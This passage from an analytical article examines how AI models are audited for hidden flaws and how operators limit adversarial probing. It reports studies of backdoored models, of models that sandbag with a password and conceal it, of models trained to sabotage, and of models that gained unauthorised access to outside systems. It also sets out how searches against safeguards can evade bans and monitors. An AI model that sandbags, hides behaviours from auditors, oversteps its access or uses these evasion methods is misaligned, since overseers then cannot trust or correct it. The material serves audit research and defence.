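|---|---|---|---|
| One position | 90–94% | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Weighted sum of all positions | 82–87% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the harder rule, the attacker's models memorised many of the poisoned examples but learned nothing that worked on new inputs.

This helps a defender who already has examples of the trigger, but not one who can only send queries. A single secret string is easy to learn from examples, so poisoning can install it, but a tester has practically no chance of guessing it. Kaneko acknowledges that getting examples remains the barrier. With access to the weights, an existing search method produced good enough examples when the trigger was one or two strings, but when ten strings had to appear together, 10,000 samples were too few in most runs.

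A trainer who can write directly into the weights does not face this limit. Kaneko notes that in 2024 Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) describes backdoors that nobody can feasibly detect, even from the full weights, if training ends with obfuscation, a step that makes the model's workings unreadable. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this far from practical. Obfuscation also hides the backdoor only among other obfuscated models, so an auditor who expected an ordinary model would have reason to be suspicious.

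Their own backdoors need no obfuscation and work in deep networks, but only in those with a fixed random first layer and certain restrictions on the later layers. The backdoor gives its owner pairs of very different inputs that the network treats as nearly identical. Honestly trained networks of this type also contain such pairs, and their weights follow almost the same distribution as those of backdoored networks, so even unlimited computing power would hardly help an auditor tell which networks are backdoored. The difference is that the trainer of a backdoored network knows some of the pairs, which nobody else can feasibly find.

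### What access to the weights adds

White-box tools have done well on simpler triggers. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used internal features to separate triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, although they already knew the triggers. Microsoft has a scanner that looks for unknown triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner's developers evaluated it on models with up to 14 billion parameters, but it has no formal guarantee and may miss triggers that depend on context.

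Srivastava also proves that a white-box tester can estimate the risk despite a rare trigger. But the theorem assumes that the tester also has inputs from real use, which would be enough to estimate the risk without the weights. If the tester can measure the harm in each reply, averaging it over about 18,500 real inputs gives the risk to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. The theorem's formula requires nearly a million inputs for the same precision, even with a perfect tool for reading the hidden switch.

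A defender can also wait for the trigger to arrive. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a defender who sees one input at a time and must decide whether it activates a backdoor. If the model belongs to a class that is efficiently learnable, the defender can train copies on the model's answers to ordinary inputs and check whether they agree with the model on the suspicious input. The training inputs almost certainly do not include the trigger, so the copies are unlikely to contain the backdoor. For programs in general, the defence fails if certain cryptographic assumptions hold. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the construction behind that result, but they think a trained model could plausibly be hard to read in a looser sense.

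### What testers can conclude from a clean run

Srivastava concludes that black-box testing alone cannot give worst-case guarantees, and recommends combining it with other measures, such as monitoring the system in use. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must accept the risk of a backdoor. They suggest precautions that do not depend on detection, such as having the trainer prove that it followed the agreed procedure with genuinely random numbers. Kaneko thinks the poisoning result favours the defender, but the defender in that result has white-box access and examples of the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues, whose method also needs the weights, warn that a clean result does not prove that a model has no hidden behaviour.

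The value of a search that finds no failures therefore depends on where a failure might come from. If an honest developer's model fails by accident, we have no reason to expect its failures to be scattered like the values of a hash. An adaptive search can then make progress, so finding nothing is evidence against hidden failures, although none of these theorems shows how strong that evidence is.

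A model might also learn on its own to behave well when it notices signs of a test, a possibility that motivated Christiano and colleagues. The absence of those signs would then trigger the failure. That absence is rare in testing and common in use, even though no one has kept a trigger secret. Testers could look for this kind of failure by making tests more realistic.

A trainer can plant a trigger that is as hard to guess as a password. A million random queries without a failure support an upper limit of about 3 in a million on the failure rate in the tested distribution, but the bank's classifier would pass that test whether or not it had its 20-letter trigger.

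## Black-box audits tested against known flaws

A search that finds no failures is good evidence that a system has none only if the search would probably have found one that was there. To compare attack campaigns with clean prompts, Kaur had to assume how often a campaign breaks safe and unsafe models. Researchers can measure such rates by planting a flaw in a model and giving the model to an auditor who does not know what the flaw is. If some of the models have no planted flaw, the experiment also shows how often the auditor raises a false alarm.

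### Planted flaws in clinical models

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* used eight models that predict how stroke patients will fare. The researchers made three copies of each and planted one flaw in every copy. Some copies predicted too low a risk for one group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay. The errors were large. For example, a patient with a 50% risk would get a prediction of 27% if they belonged to the group whose risk was underestimated.

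The auditor was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which saw only the models' numerical predictions and audited each of the 32 models three times. It made a median of 12 calls to its query tool per run (range 7 to 21). Each call ran a program that could query the model on a table of invented patients, so the number of individual queries, which the study does not report, was probably far higher.

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the result is effectively 23 flaws out of 24, with a 95% interval of 80% to 99% for the success rate. The one flaw it missed was the smallest of the reversals. A program the researchers wrote to look for these three kinds of flaw found all 24. The prompt also listed the three kinds, so the experiment does not show how well GPT-6 Astra would find an unexpected kind of flaw.

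The audit also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that could be checked, 60% failed a test the researchers had set in advance. Most of those described real effects that were too small to pass, but 15% of all the checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model. The planted flaw came first in 68 of the 69 successful lists, but this ranking is less useful because 21 of the 24 runs on clean models also listed at least one problem. A user therefore has to check each report with further queries, which is easy when queries are nearly free and every reply is a precise number.

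### Auditing games with language models

In an auditing game, one team plants a flaw in a model and another team tries to find it. Anthropic ran such a game in 2025 with a language model that had learned to exploit faults in how its answers were scored and to hide that it did so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four auditing teams discovered this hidden objective. People cannot replay a game once they know the answer, so Anthropic also built automated auditors. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes one that holds hundreds of conversations in parallel and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

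Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested the audit that Anthropic performs before releasing a model. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two clean ones. Three catches out of three are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37% at 95% confidence, by the same calculation that gives the rule of three. The sabotaging models had also not learned to hide their sabotage.

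Concealment made a large difference in a game run by the UK AI Security Institute. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how auditors received five models, two of which were sandbagging, or deliberately performing below their ability in tests. Cedar imitated a much smaller model unless the prompt began with a password, and Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges. Of the three honest models, two had distracting habits, such as switching languages mid-answer, and the third was a small model padded with layers that did nothing, so that it looked weak for its size.

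In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours. They could query the models and inspect their internal states, but could not train them. They relied mainly on prompting and reading transcripts, and classified one of the five models correctly, whereas calling every model honest would have got three right. They were more than 90% sure that each of the honest models was sandbagging, and concluded that Cedar was the only one fit to deploy.

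Unlike a rare trigger, Cedar's flaw affected practically every test the auditors ran, because they did not have the password. They could see the model's wrong answers without searching for them, but they did not know how well it could do. Cedar had learned to copy an honest but weak model, so its mistakes looked like that kind of model's. More queries of the same kind would have produced more mistakes that looked just as innocent.

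In the second phase, the auditors had 80 more person-hours and could train the models on up to 16 correct examples. Training on a single example raised Cedar's scores sharply, which revealed that it was sandbagging. The auditors ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking challenges, where later analysis showed it would also have worked, and they ended with two correct classifications. But training sometimes improved honest models too, so Taylor and colleagues recommend it more for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. They caution that one auditing team and ten models, including those in a practice game, are too few to estimate a detection rate.

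### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test with 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, in four versions each. Those four versions differed in how the model learned the behaviour and how it learned not to confess to it.

The auditor, a smaller language model called Claude Haiku 4.5, could write up to 25,000 tokens during an investigation and then make ten guesses. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right. The auditor made 16 attempts on every model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 attempts per set.

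The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a helper model to write many different opening passages, which the target then continued as raw text, outside the usual conversation format. This is still black-box access, but an ordinary chat window does not offer it. When given the raw-text tool without the helper, the auditor left it unused in two thirds of its attempts and did no better than with chat.

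Results varied widely between models. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that learned their behaviour from documents describing it. No tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on models that learned from example conversations and then went through the stricter of the two trainings against confessing. Tools that examine the model's internals helped on the easiest group of models but did worse than chat on the versions with the stricter training.

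One of the behaviours appeared only when users said they were researchers at Anthropic, in which case the model gave them only positive feedback. Chatting with the model rarely revealed this. Another tool had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. With that clue, the auditor found the behaviour in 29 of 32 attempts on two of the versions. A model's output can therefore reveal a trigger that a tester would be unlikely to guess, at least when the model's training contained many examples of it.

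| Audit | Access | Budget | Planted flaws found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical models | Numerical predictions | 12 tool calls (median), many queries each | 69 of 72 runs | 60% of checkable reports failed the check |
| Sandbagging, first phase | Queries and internal states | 160 person-hours | 1 of 2 models | 3 of 3 honest models |
| Sandbagging, second phase | The same, plus training | 80 more person-hours | 1 of 2 models | 2 of 3 honest models |
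| AuditBench, chat | Conversation only | 25,000 tokens, ten guesses | 35.5% of attempts | No clean models in the test |
| AuditBench, best tool | Conversation and raw text | 25,000 tokens, ten guesses | 58.0% of attempts | No clean models in the test |

These hit rates limit how reassuring a clean audit can be. Suppose an auditor thinks a model is equally likely to have one of the AuditBench behaviours or none. The best tool misses a planted behaviour 42% of the time. Even if it never raised a false alarm, an investigation that found nothing would only lower the probability of a hidden behaviour from 50% to about 30%.

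An audit can also fail because the test model barely shows the behaviour it was trained to have. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 smaller AuditBench models, based on Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model did. Only seven passed, so an auditor who finds nothing in one of the other six may have had little to find.

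### Explanations that expose a backdoor

An auditor who checks each input as it arrives doesn't have to guess the trigger. Liu and Zou tested this approach in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (August 2026), using text classifiers built from two language models with about 7 billion parameters each. The classifiers returned a label with a short explanation. Backdoors planted in training forced a particular label whenever a trigger appeared in the text.

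The auditor had 256 clean examples but did not know the trigger, the weights or the token probabilities. The method measures how much of the explanation's wording comes from the input, on the theory that the explanation for a forced label will have little to do with the input. For each label, the auditor sets a cutoff that would flag about 5% of clean inputs. Checking a new input then takes one query.

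Across five datasets and four standard kinds of attack, this method missed fewer attacks than any other detector tested. But those attackers had not tried to control the explanations. For backdoors that also shaped the explanation, Liu and Zou added checks that take up to ten more queries per input. These checks recovered only some of the lost signal.

A 5% false-alarm rate is also high for a rare trigger. If one input in 10,000 contains the trigger, a million inputs will include 100 that contain it and produce about 50,000 false alarms. The method needs an explanation to examine, so it cannot work with a safeguard that replies only "blocked" or "allowed".

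### How many queries a fairness audit needs

Fairness audits often estimate a single number, which makes it easier to calculate how many queries they need. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, study the gap between groups' average decisions, such as the difference between men's and women's loan approval rates. With more than two groups, they use the largest gap between any pair.

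The direct way to measure the gap between two groups is to query the model on randomly chosen people from each group and compare its average outputs. Estimating the gap to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes at most about 770 people per group. Estimating it to within 1 point takes about 19,200. Neither number depends on how complicated the model is.

An auditor who knows what kind of rule the model follows may need far fewer queries. If a bank approves everyone above some income, the auditor can find the cutoff by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, as with the payment filter, and then calculate the gap from population data. More generally, the auditor can keep a list of the rules that fit the answers so far and ask about people for whom those rules give different answers. However, the auditor ends up with a copy of a model that its owner may want to keep secret.

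Ajarra and Basu propose queries that reveal less. The auditor submits one person from each group and learns only the differences between their decisions. For a precision of ε and a small permitted chance of error, the number of these queries must be at least on the order of

max { min(s, 1/(2ε)), D }

The number of comparisons that a rule could change one at a time, while leaving the others as they were, is s. Each of these comparisons needs its own check, as in Angluin's search for a secret string. s is at most 1/(2ε), or 50 for a precision of 1%, because rarer differences hardly affect the result. D measures how rich the class of possible rules is.

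They also give a method that needs at most on the order of (D + ln(4/δ))/ε queries, where δ is the permitted chance of error. With D = 10, a precision of 1% and a 5% chance of error, this is about 1,400 queries, ignoring constant factors, compared with 38,400 for direct sampling. The saving depends on knowing the class of rules, which nobody knows for a language model. Since direct sampling can estimate the gap no matter how large D is, the lower bound cannot apply to estimating the gap alone. It makes sense if the auditor also wants to learn where in the population the differences arise.

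### When the audited firm can change its answers

All of these numbers apply only if the firm replies honestly. A firm that recognises an auditor could answer from a fairer model than the one it uses for customers. If it did so every time, its replies would be identical to a fair firm's, and no number of queries would expose it.

Ajarra and Basu analyse a more limited kind of cheating. The firm watches the auditor's running estimate and falsifies some comparisons when the estimate starts to look bad, but it falsifies any given comparison with a probability below one half. A modified version of their method then needs about as many queries as before, plus an amount that depends on how much the firm cheats. This matches the general result that noisy replies are useless when half of them are wrong. The one-half limit is a weak assumption, because a firm with something to hide has no reason to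 stay below it.

A firm could also answer honestly and change the model after the audit. Ajarra and Basu describe an earlier method, by Yan and Zhang, that keeps querying the model until every rule still consistent with the answers has the same gap on a given set of people. If the firm then switched to a rule of the same class with a different gap, the new rule would contradict at least one recorded answer. To catch the contradiction, the auditor has to ask the same questions again, preferably through an account that looks like any other customer's, though operators' bans on suspicious accounts can interfere.

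### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough

An auditor who checks an ordinary significance test after every reply, and stops once the result looks bad, will eventually judge a sound model to be flawed. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that works like a series of bets and stays valid however often the auditor checks it.

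Suppose a developer claims that its model is right at least 80% of the time in every sizeable group of inputs, and an auditor suspects that the rate for chemistry questions is only 50%. The auditor starts with a stake of 1. Each wrong answer multiplies the stake by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. If the model is right exactly 80% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1, so the auditor cannot expect to gain. The chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, no matter how the auditor picks the questions or decides when to stop. The auditor can therefore reject the claim if the stake reaches 20. Four wrong answers in a row would be enough, and with a true rate of 50% the test would take about 15 replies on average.

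Zhou and colleagues tested the approach on science questions with simulated weaknesses. An auditor who already knew which group of questions was faulty needed 15 to 25 observations to confirm the failure. An auditor who has to find the group first needs more. Their definition of a failure also requires the group to make up a minimum share of all inputs (5% in the experiments), so the result doesn't apply to failures that occur once in a million queries.

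Passing a model takes longer than failing it, because the auditor must set a query budget in advance and spend all of it before declaring a pass. Zhou and colleagues proved that if a procedure wrongly passes a flawed model at most 5% of the time, its chance of correctly passing a sound model before the budget runs out is also at most 5%. Until then, an auditor who is about to find a failure may have seen exactly the same replies as an auditor who will never find one.

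A pass at the end of the budget applies only to the search the auditor carried out. In the experiments, auditors with weak sampling plans often passed faulty models. The better auditors needed more observations to pass a sound model, because they kept finding the questions that were hardest for it.

### How far the "verification tax" reaches

In April 2026, Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, argued that better models are harder to audit. The result concerns calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right in 80% of the cases where it states 80% confidence. Wang shows that when an auditor estimates the average calibration error from m randomly drawn questions with known answers, the worst-case error of the estimate is about

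(Lε/m)^(1/3)

Here ε is the model's error rate, and L limits how sharply the mismatch can change with the stated confidence. Because of the cube root, halving the estimate's error takes eight times as many questions.

Under the formula, an audit with the same number of questions has a smaller error when the model's error rate ε is lower. The audit becomes harder only if the auditor wants its precision to improve in step with the model. The figures below take L = 1 and ignore constant factors.

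| Model's error rate | Questions for a precision of 2 percentage points | Questions for a precision of half the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 20,000 | about 310 |
| 2% | 2,500 | 20,000 |

The questions behind both columns are reasonable. With the better model, it is easier to tell whether stated confidence is off by more than 2 points, but harder to tell whether the few remaining errors come with suitable doubt, because rare failures take many samples to measure.

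Wang also wrongly applies the calibration limit to differences in accuracy. On the 1,534 law questions in MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, the best and worst of three models differ by 4 percentage points. Wang counts this as noise because the calibration limit is 17.5 points. Wang's own formula for accuracy gives a limit of about 2.3 points, so the difference is probably real. Wang makes the same mistake in claiming that the three models cannot be ranked on 65% of MMLU's subjects. When Wang uses the accuracy formula for 64 comparisons between well-known models, 77% of the differences exceed the limit.

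Another of Wang's theorems states that no auditor can measure calibration without knowing the correct answers, even by asking a second model to judge. The proof compares two worlds in which each model's outputs are the same and only the correct answers differ. The result holds in the worst case, but a judge that knows the subject provides information about the correct answers.

The most useful result for auditors is that adaptive querying reduces the error to about (ε/m)^(1/2), which does not depend on L. In this kind of audit, correct answers are scarcer than queries, so the auditor asks the model for its confidence on many questions and then gets correct answers only where they are most informative. For ε = 16%, L = 1 and 10,000 correct answers, the error is 0.4 percentage points instead of 2.5, again ignoring constants.

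### How much access an auditor needs

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is too little for a rigorous audit, because an auditor with the weights can mount stronger attacks and retrain the model. Some of the planted-flaw experiments seem to be evidence against this view. In the clinical study, loading the weights of two networks barely improved GPT-6 Astra's description of them, and the best tools in AuditBench were black-box.

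These results are weak evidence against wider access, because an auditor with the weights can still send every query that an outsider can. White-box tools lowered the success rate in parts of AuditBench when their noisy output or false leads distracted the auditor, a small language model. A better auditor might ignore the noise, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that how a tool is packaged may matter less as auditors improve. The sandbagging game supports Casper and colleagues more directly, since the auditors exposed Cedar only after they could train it. But some backdoors are undetectable even with full access.

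Outside testing can be useful even when outsiders have no better tools than the developer. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Although the company had complete access all along, it noticed the omission only while gathering records requested by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

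METR's reviews show how much an auditor can learn without sending any queries. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal version of a report in which Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. METR's best guess was that this rating was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested, a conclusion no one could have reached by questioning the models from outside.

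Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that some misalignment may appear only in certain contexts and be harder to find than the company expects. A planted-flaw experiment could test how hard such misalignment is to find, if the planted behaviour were equally well hidden.

Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review, but it redacted nothing. According to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, Anthropic also began that month to give six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team, with company hardware and office space, and it has no veto over their risk analysis. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had already assessed AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

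Closer access can change an auditor's conclusions. METR drew on extensive private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

Outsiders cannot fully check that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. A black-box test gives an auditor less information, but anyone who can query the same version of the model can repeat it.

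## How operators limit what queries reveal

Anyone with access to a model can repeat a black-box test, but the operator decides how long that access lasts. Operators can also limit the number of queries, reduce the information in each reply, or increase the penalty for queries that get an account flagged for suspected misuse. All of these measures affect honest users and independent testers too.

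### Rate limits

A rate limit caps how many queries an account can send in a given time. It does not change what a reply reveals or the consequences of a flagged query. A search of 660,000 queries, the number UK AISI needed against Anthropic's classifiers, would take about eight days at one query a second and 660 days at 1,000 queries a day. Ten accounts in parallel would cut the 660 days to 66. With a limit of R queries per account per day, a search of m queries needs at least m/R account-days, which an attacker can spread over many accounts or many days.

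Operators also can't set the limit very low, because some honest customers run whole products on a model and may send more queries than an attacker. A rate limit is therefore most useful when new accounts are hard to get.

### Bans and the price of a flag

If an operator closes an account after k flags, a search that produces F flags in total needs at least F/k accounts, because each account can receive at most k flags.

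Consider a search of 100,000 queries at 0.05 cents each, about what UK AISI paid per query on accounts exempt from bans. The queries cost $50. Now suppose half of them draw a flag, the operator closes an account after five flags, and each new account costs the attacker $2. The search then needs 10,000 accounts at a total cost of $20,000, and the average price of a query rises from 0.05 cents to about 20 cents. In general, the price per query is

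c + f × a / k

where c is the price of the query itself, f the share of queries that draw a flag, and a the price of an account.

A low k is expensive for attackers but also closes honest accounts sooner. The last column below assumes that the operator wrongly flags one in 1,000 honest queries and that flags never expire.

| Flags before closure | Accounts the search needs | Price per query | Honest queries before closure, on average |
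|---|---|---|---|
| No bans | 1 | 0.05 cents | no limit |
| 50 | 1,000 | 2 cents | 50,000 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 20 cents | 5,000 |
| 1 | 50,000 | $1 | 1,000 |

If an operator closed accounts after five flags, a developer who sends 1,000 honest queries a day would lose the account in about five days. Letting old flags expire would protect occasional users but would help this developer less.

When avoiding flags matters more than saving queries, the search with the fewest queries may not be the best. Repeatedly halving the range of possible amounts finds the cutoff of the bank's faulty payment filter in 20 queries, but about half of them hit the block. Trying every amount from one dollar upwards takes 50,100 queries and hits the block only once.

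The example assumes that the operator cannot link accounts, so each new account starts with no flags. If the operator could always recognise the same person, the search would end at the fifth flag no matter how much the attacker spent. In Vaudenay's attack on TLS, the server similarly limited the attacker by ending the session after one wrong guess.

In practice, operators can link some accounts. Anthropic traced the distillation campaigns it reported in February 2026 through IP addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. But it also found that new accounts replaced the banned ones, and that one reselling network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, twice as many as the example requires. Bans raise the costs of a network that size but don't stop it. Individuals have fewer options. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor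 and colleagues, 2024) reports that suspensions without refunds soon cost a tester hundreds of dollars, and that companies also block the tester's credit cards and email addresses.

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), nearly eight times the 1.45 million that the January edition gave for the previous six months. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the same period, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, about 11% of the number appealed. These figures don't show how many bans were mistaken, because most banned users did not appeal and many of the accounts may have been fraudulent. The total also includes bans unrelated to harmful requests, since Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported location as a reason for a ban.

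### Identity checks

Identity checks make accounts more expensive to obtain and easier to link. If each verified person could hold only one account, the search in the example would need 10,000 real, stolen or forged identities. Anthropic says it has strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

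Identity checks also make auditors easier to recognise, which helps a firm that wants to give them better answers than its customers get.

### Giving less away in each reply

Hiding token probabilities and visible reasoning reduces the information in each reply. The attacks that Kaneko and Baldwin measured needed roughly ten times as many queries without token probabilities as with them. A search can still succeed with very little information, as UK AISI's did using only the labels "flagged" and "not flagged". Hiding information can also hinder auditors. Longpre and colleagues note that researchers often need token scores, as well as a version of the model that does not change while they study it.

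Operators can give the same refusal for every blocked query, so that users don't learn the reason for the block. Naming one of four equally likely policy areas with each block would add two bits of information, although most users could have guessed the area from their own question. Hiding which safeguard blocked the query may matter more. Response times also have to be uniform, because they can reveal what the message hides. Padding attacks on encrypted servers still worked after operators made the error messages identical, because the timing still differed.

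Vague refusals frustrate honest users, who have to guess what went wrong. They may reword a harmless request several times, which can look like an attacker's search and lead to more flags. Longpre and colleagues describe the same difficulty for testers, who often cannot tell which safeguard they triggered.

Delay slows an adaptive search, because the tester needs each reply before choosing the next query. If the bank held every reply for a day, finding its cutoff among a million amounts by repeated halving would take 20 days. A tester who sent all million amounts at once would know the cutoff the next day, but a rate limit could prevent that. No chatbot operator could hold every answer for a day, and delaying only the refusals would achieve little, because the pause would reveal the block. Operators can more easily delay the ban, by recording flags silently and closing the account later.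 The attacker then does not learn which queries were flagged, but can keep using the account in the meantime.

Operators can make each reply less reliable by adding random variation. Flipping 10% of replies at random roughly doubles the number of queries a well-planned search needs, but a safeguard that did this would also answer a tenth of the requests it should block.

An operator could instead block 10% of acceptable requests at random and never allow a forbidden one. This protects less, because a balanced question yields about 0.76 bits, compared with 0.53 when replies flip in both directions. An attacker looking for one input that gets through would need only about 11% more queries, because an "allowed" reply is always correct. That protection seems too small to justify refusing a tenth of honest users' acceptable requests.

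### Monitoring across many interactions

A search that takes hundreds of thousands of queries leaves a record of similar requests, even if no single request looks alarming. Attackers of image classifiers often submit many slightly altered versions of one picture, so before 2025 researchers had built detectors that stored recent queries and looked for near-copies. Other researchers later defeated some of these detectors.

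Language models make the comparison harder, because two requests can serve the same purpose in different words. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that compares requests by meaning and across accounts. An ordinary monitor first scores each request for suspicion. The system then converts the request and its context into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers, and assigns it to the closest group of earlier requests. If the request scores high, or its group has collected enough suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether to refuse. About 99% of traffic is not noticeably delayed.

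The test of the monitor used simulated traffic in which attackers spread hacking tasks over many accounts. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any harmful request in it, and an honest conversation counted as a false alarm if the monitor refused a request in it.

| Honest traffic relative to attack traffic | Monitor | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
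| 10 times | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 times | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

At a more sensitive setting, the new monitor caught 85% of attacks amid 100 times as much honest traffic, with false alarms in 4.3% of honest conversations. The ordinary monitor caught the same share of attacks only with a false-alarm rate of 9.0%. The new monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier.

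This is an improvement, but the false-alarm rates are high for a large service. At a million honest conversations a day, a 1.47% rate would produce 14,700 wrongful refusals. If the operator closed accounts after five such refusals, an honest user would lose their account after about 340 conversations. Attacks also probably make up far less than 1% of a commercial service's traffic, and Brown and colleagues found that their monitor's advantage shrank as honest traffic grew very large.

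Six testers then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months and could see all its scores and groupings. They made more than 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user names. They found, for example, that ambiguous requests stayed in the monitor's memory too long and caused false alarms, and Brown and colleagues used this finding to improve the design. The monitor caught 82% of the sessions in which testers tried to mislead it with faked approvals and similar material.

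It also caught ordinary jailbreak attempts, which it was not designed to catch, because testers reused variants of the same attack under different user names. Flags became more likely as related activity built up across sessions, but not as a single conversation grew very long.

In the accounts example, a monitor that groups requests by content can connect two accounts that share no address or payment card, so a new account no longer gives the attacker a clean start. It is unclear how much this would hinder an automated search like UK AISI's, since the testers used other kinds of attacks.

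*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) points out that the favourable results for monitoring came from monitors that could observe the full history of replies that an attacker pooled. When a monitor cannot link users, the same requests might come from one attacker or from several strangers, and the monitor has to treat both cases alike. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), an earlier study by a team that overlaps with Brown and colleagues, also found that monitoring across many conversations helped, but that misuse split into small pieces still often went undetected.

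AI companies say they run monitoring of this general kind. Anthropic describes classifiers and "behavioral fingerprinting" that look for distillation, and tools that detect coordinated activity across many accounts. It also shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. Its announcement gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so outsiders can't compare these tools with the research systems. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or modifying code, that may be innocent or abusive depending on context. Wider monitoring supplies some of that context but can't remove the ambiguity.

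### The cost to privacy and legitimate work

To link accounts, an operator has to keep and compare conversations, payment details and connection records, including those of people who have done nothing wrong. This can identify individuals. Anthropic says request metadata led it to specific researchers at DeepSeek and, in Moonshot's case, matched the public profiles of senior staff. The same methods could identify a journalist or an auditor who had good reason to stay anonymous.

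Bans also affect legitimate research. In October 2026, OpenAI closed the account of security researcher @log4j, which held about $500 of credit, for "cyber abuse", according to 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026). The researcher had been using OpenAI's tools to study the software of their own Samsung television. OpenAI restored the account after 11 days and apologised. An OpenAI researcher had already said that such blocks were mostly accidental, because the line between allowed and blocked use is hard to draw.

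VPNLab's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) reports that Anthropic's coding tool refused some users' reverse-engineering requests, and that some people who study their own devices were moving to open-weight models, which run on a user's own computer. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) had described the same shift among security researchers in July. Strict rules can therefore push careful users, as well as careless ones, towards models whose use no operator can monitor.

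Account closures make safeguards hard to test, because a successful safeguard flags nearly everything an auditor sends. To support the claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmful prompts get through, an auditor must see the safeguard block about 3,000 in a row. If the operator closes each account after five flags, that takes about 600 accounts. An auditor who stops when the first account closes can conclude only that fewer than about 45% get through.

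### Safe harbours for testers

Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of service of leading AI companies prohibited much of this testing. They knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, and reported that fear of suspension led some testers to choose less sensitive topics or share their findings with only a few people. One of the two voluntary commitments they proposed was a legal safe harbour, under which a company would promise not to sue anyone who tests in good faith and follows set rules, such as reporting flaws promptly and leaving other people's data alone. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) made the case to US policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*.

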